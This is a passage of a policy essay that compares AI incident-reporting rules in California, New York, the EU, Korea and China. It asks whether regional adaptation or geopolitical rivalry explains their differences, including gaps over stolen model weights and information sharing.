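Both defenders and critics of regional rules could cite this record as support. One way to separate the causes of divergence is to look at the gaps between governments that have no reason to compete over AI as rival powers. California and New York are in the same country and share most of their legal text, yet they chose different deadlines and offices, and they start the clock at slightly different points. Such differences come from ordinary lawmaking, as the EU's graded deadlines and Korea's extra criteria probably do. Regional adaptation can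 be blamed for these differences, but they are mostly cosmetic or costly and create little danger.

The difference over stolen weights is harder to explain this way. The two states' rules omit thefts that cause no injury because one state copied the other, while the EU's rules include them because its drafters chose different wording. The EU's divergence therefore preserved a warning that was lost when the states' rules converged. California's wording may simply reflect a compromise over how much developers should have to disclose, since neither rivalry nor local culture seems to explain it.

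Rivalry explains the access restrictions much better than regional adaptation does, and probably China's absence from the measurement network too. It is also the most likely reason Washington and Beijing prefer a private channel to a public agreement. These gaps would remain even if all the texts were identical. If China adopted California's law word for word, Chinese developers would report to a Chinese office, which would have no more reason than before to share the information with California.

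The two causes reinforce each other. A government that distrusts a rival can describe its secrecy as respect for national circumstances, and different forms and definitions give officials an innocent reason not to share. Rivalry does not explain everything. The United States denied its closest allies access to some models in June, and Google and Meta stayed out of a declaration that their American competitors signed. Rivals can also cooperate. The United States and China agreed to discuss incidents before the G7 had agreed how to coordinate its own four groups.

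It helps to judge a regional frontier rule by whether the gap would close if the drafters copied their neighbour's text. If it would, lawyers can fix it in the next amendment. Copying text would not fix the missing warning to Nairobi. For that, the governments that receive reports would have to promise to pass them on, including to countries with no frontier developers and little to offer in return.
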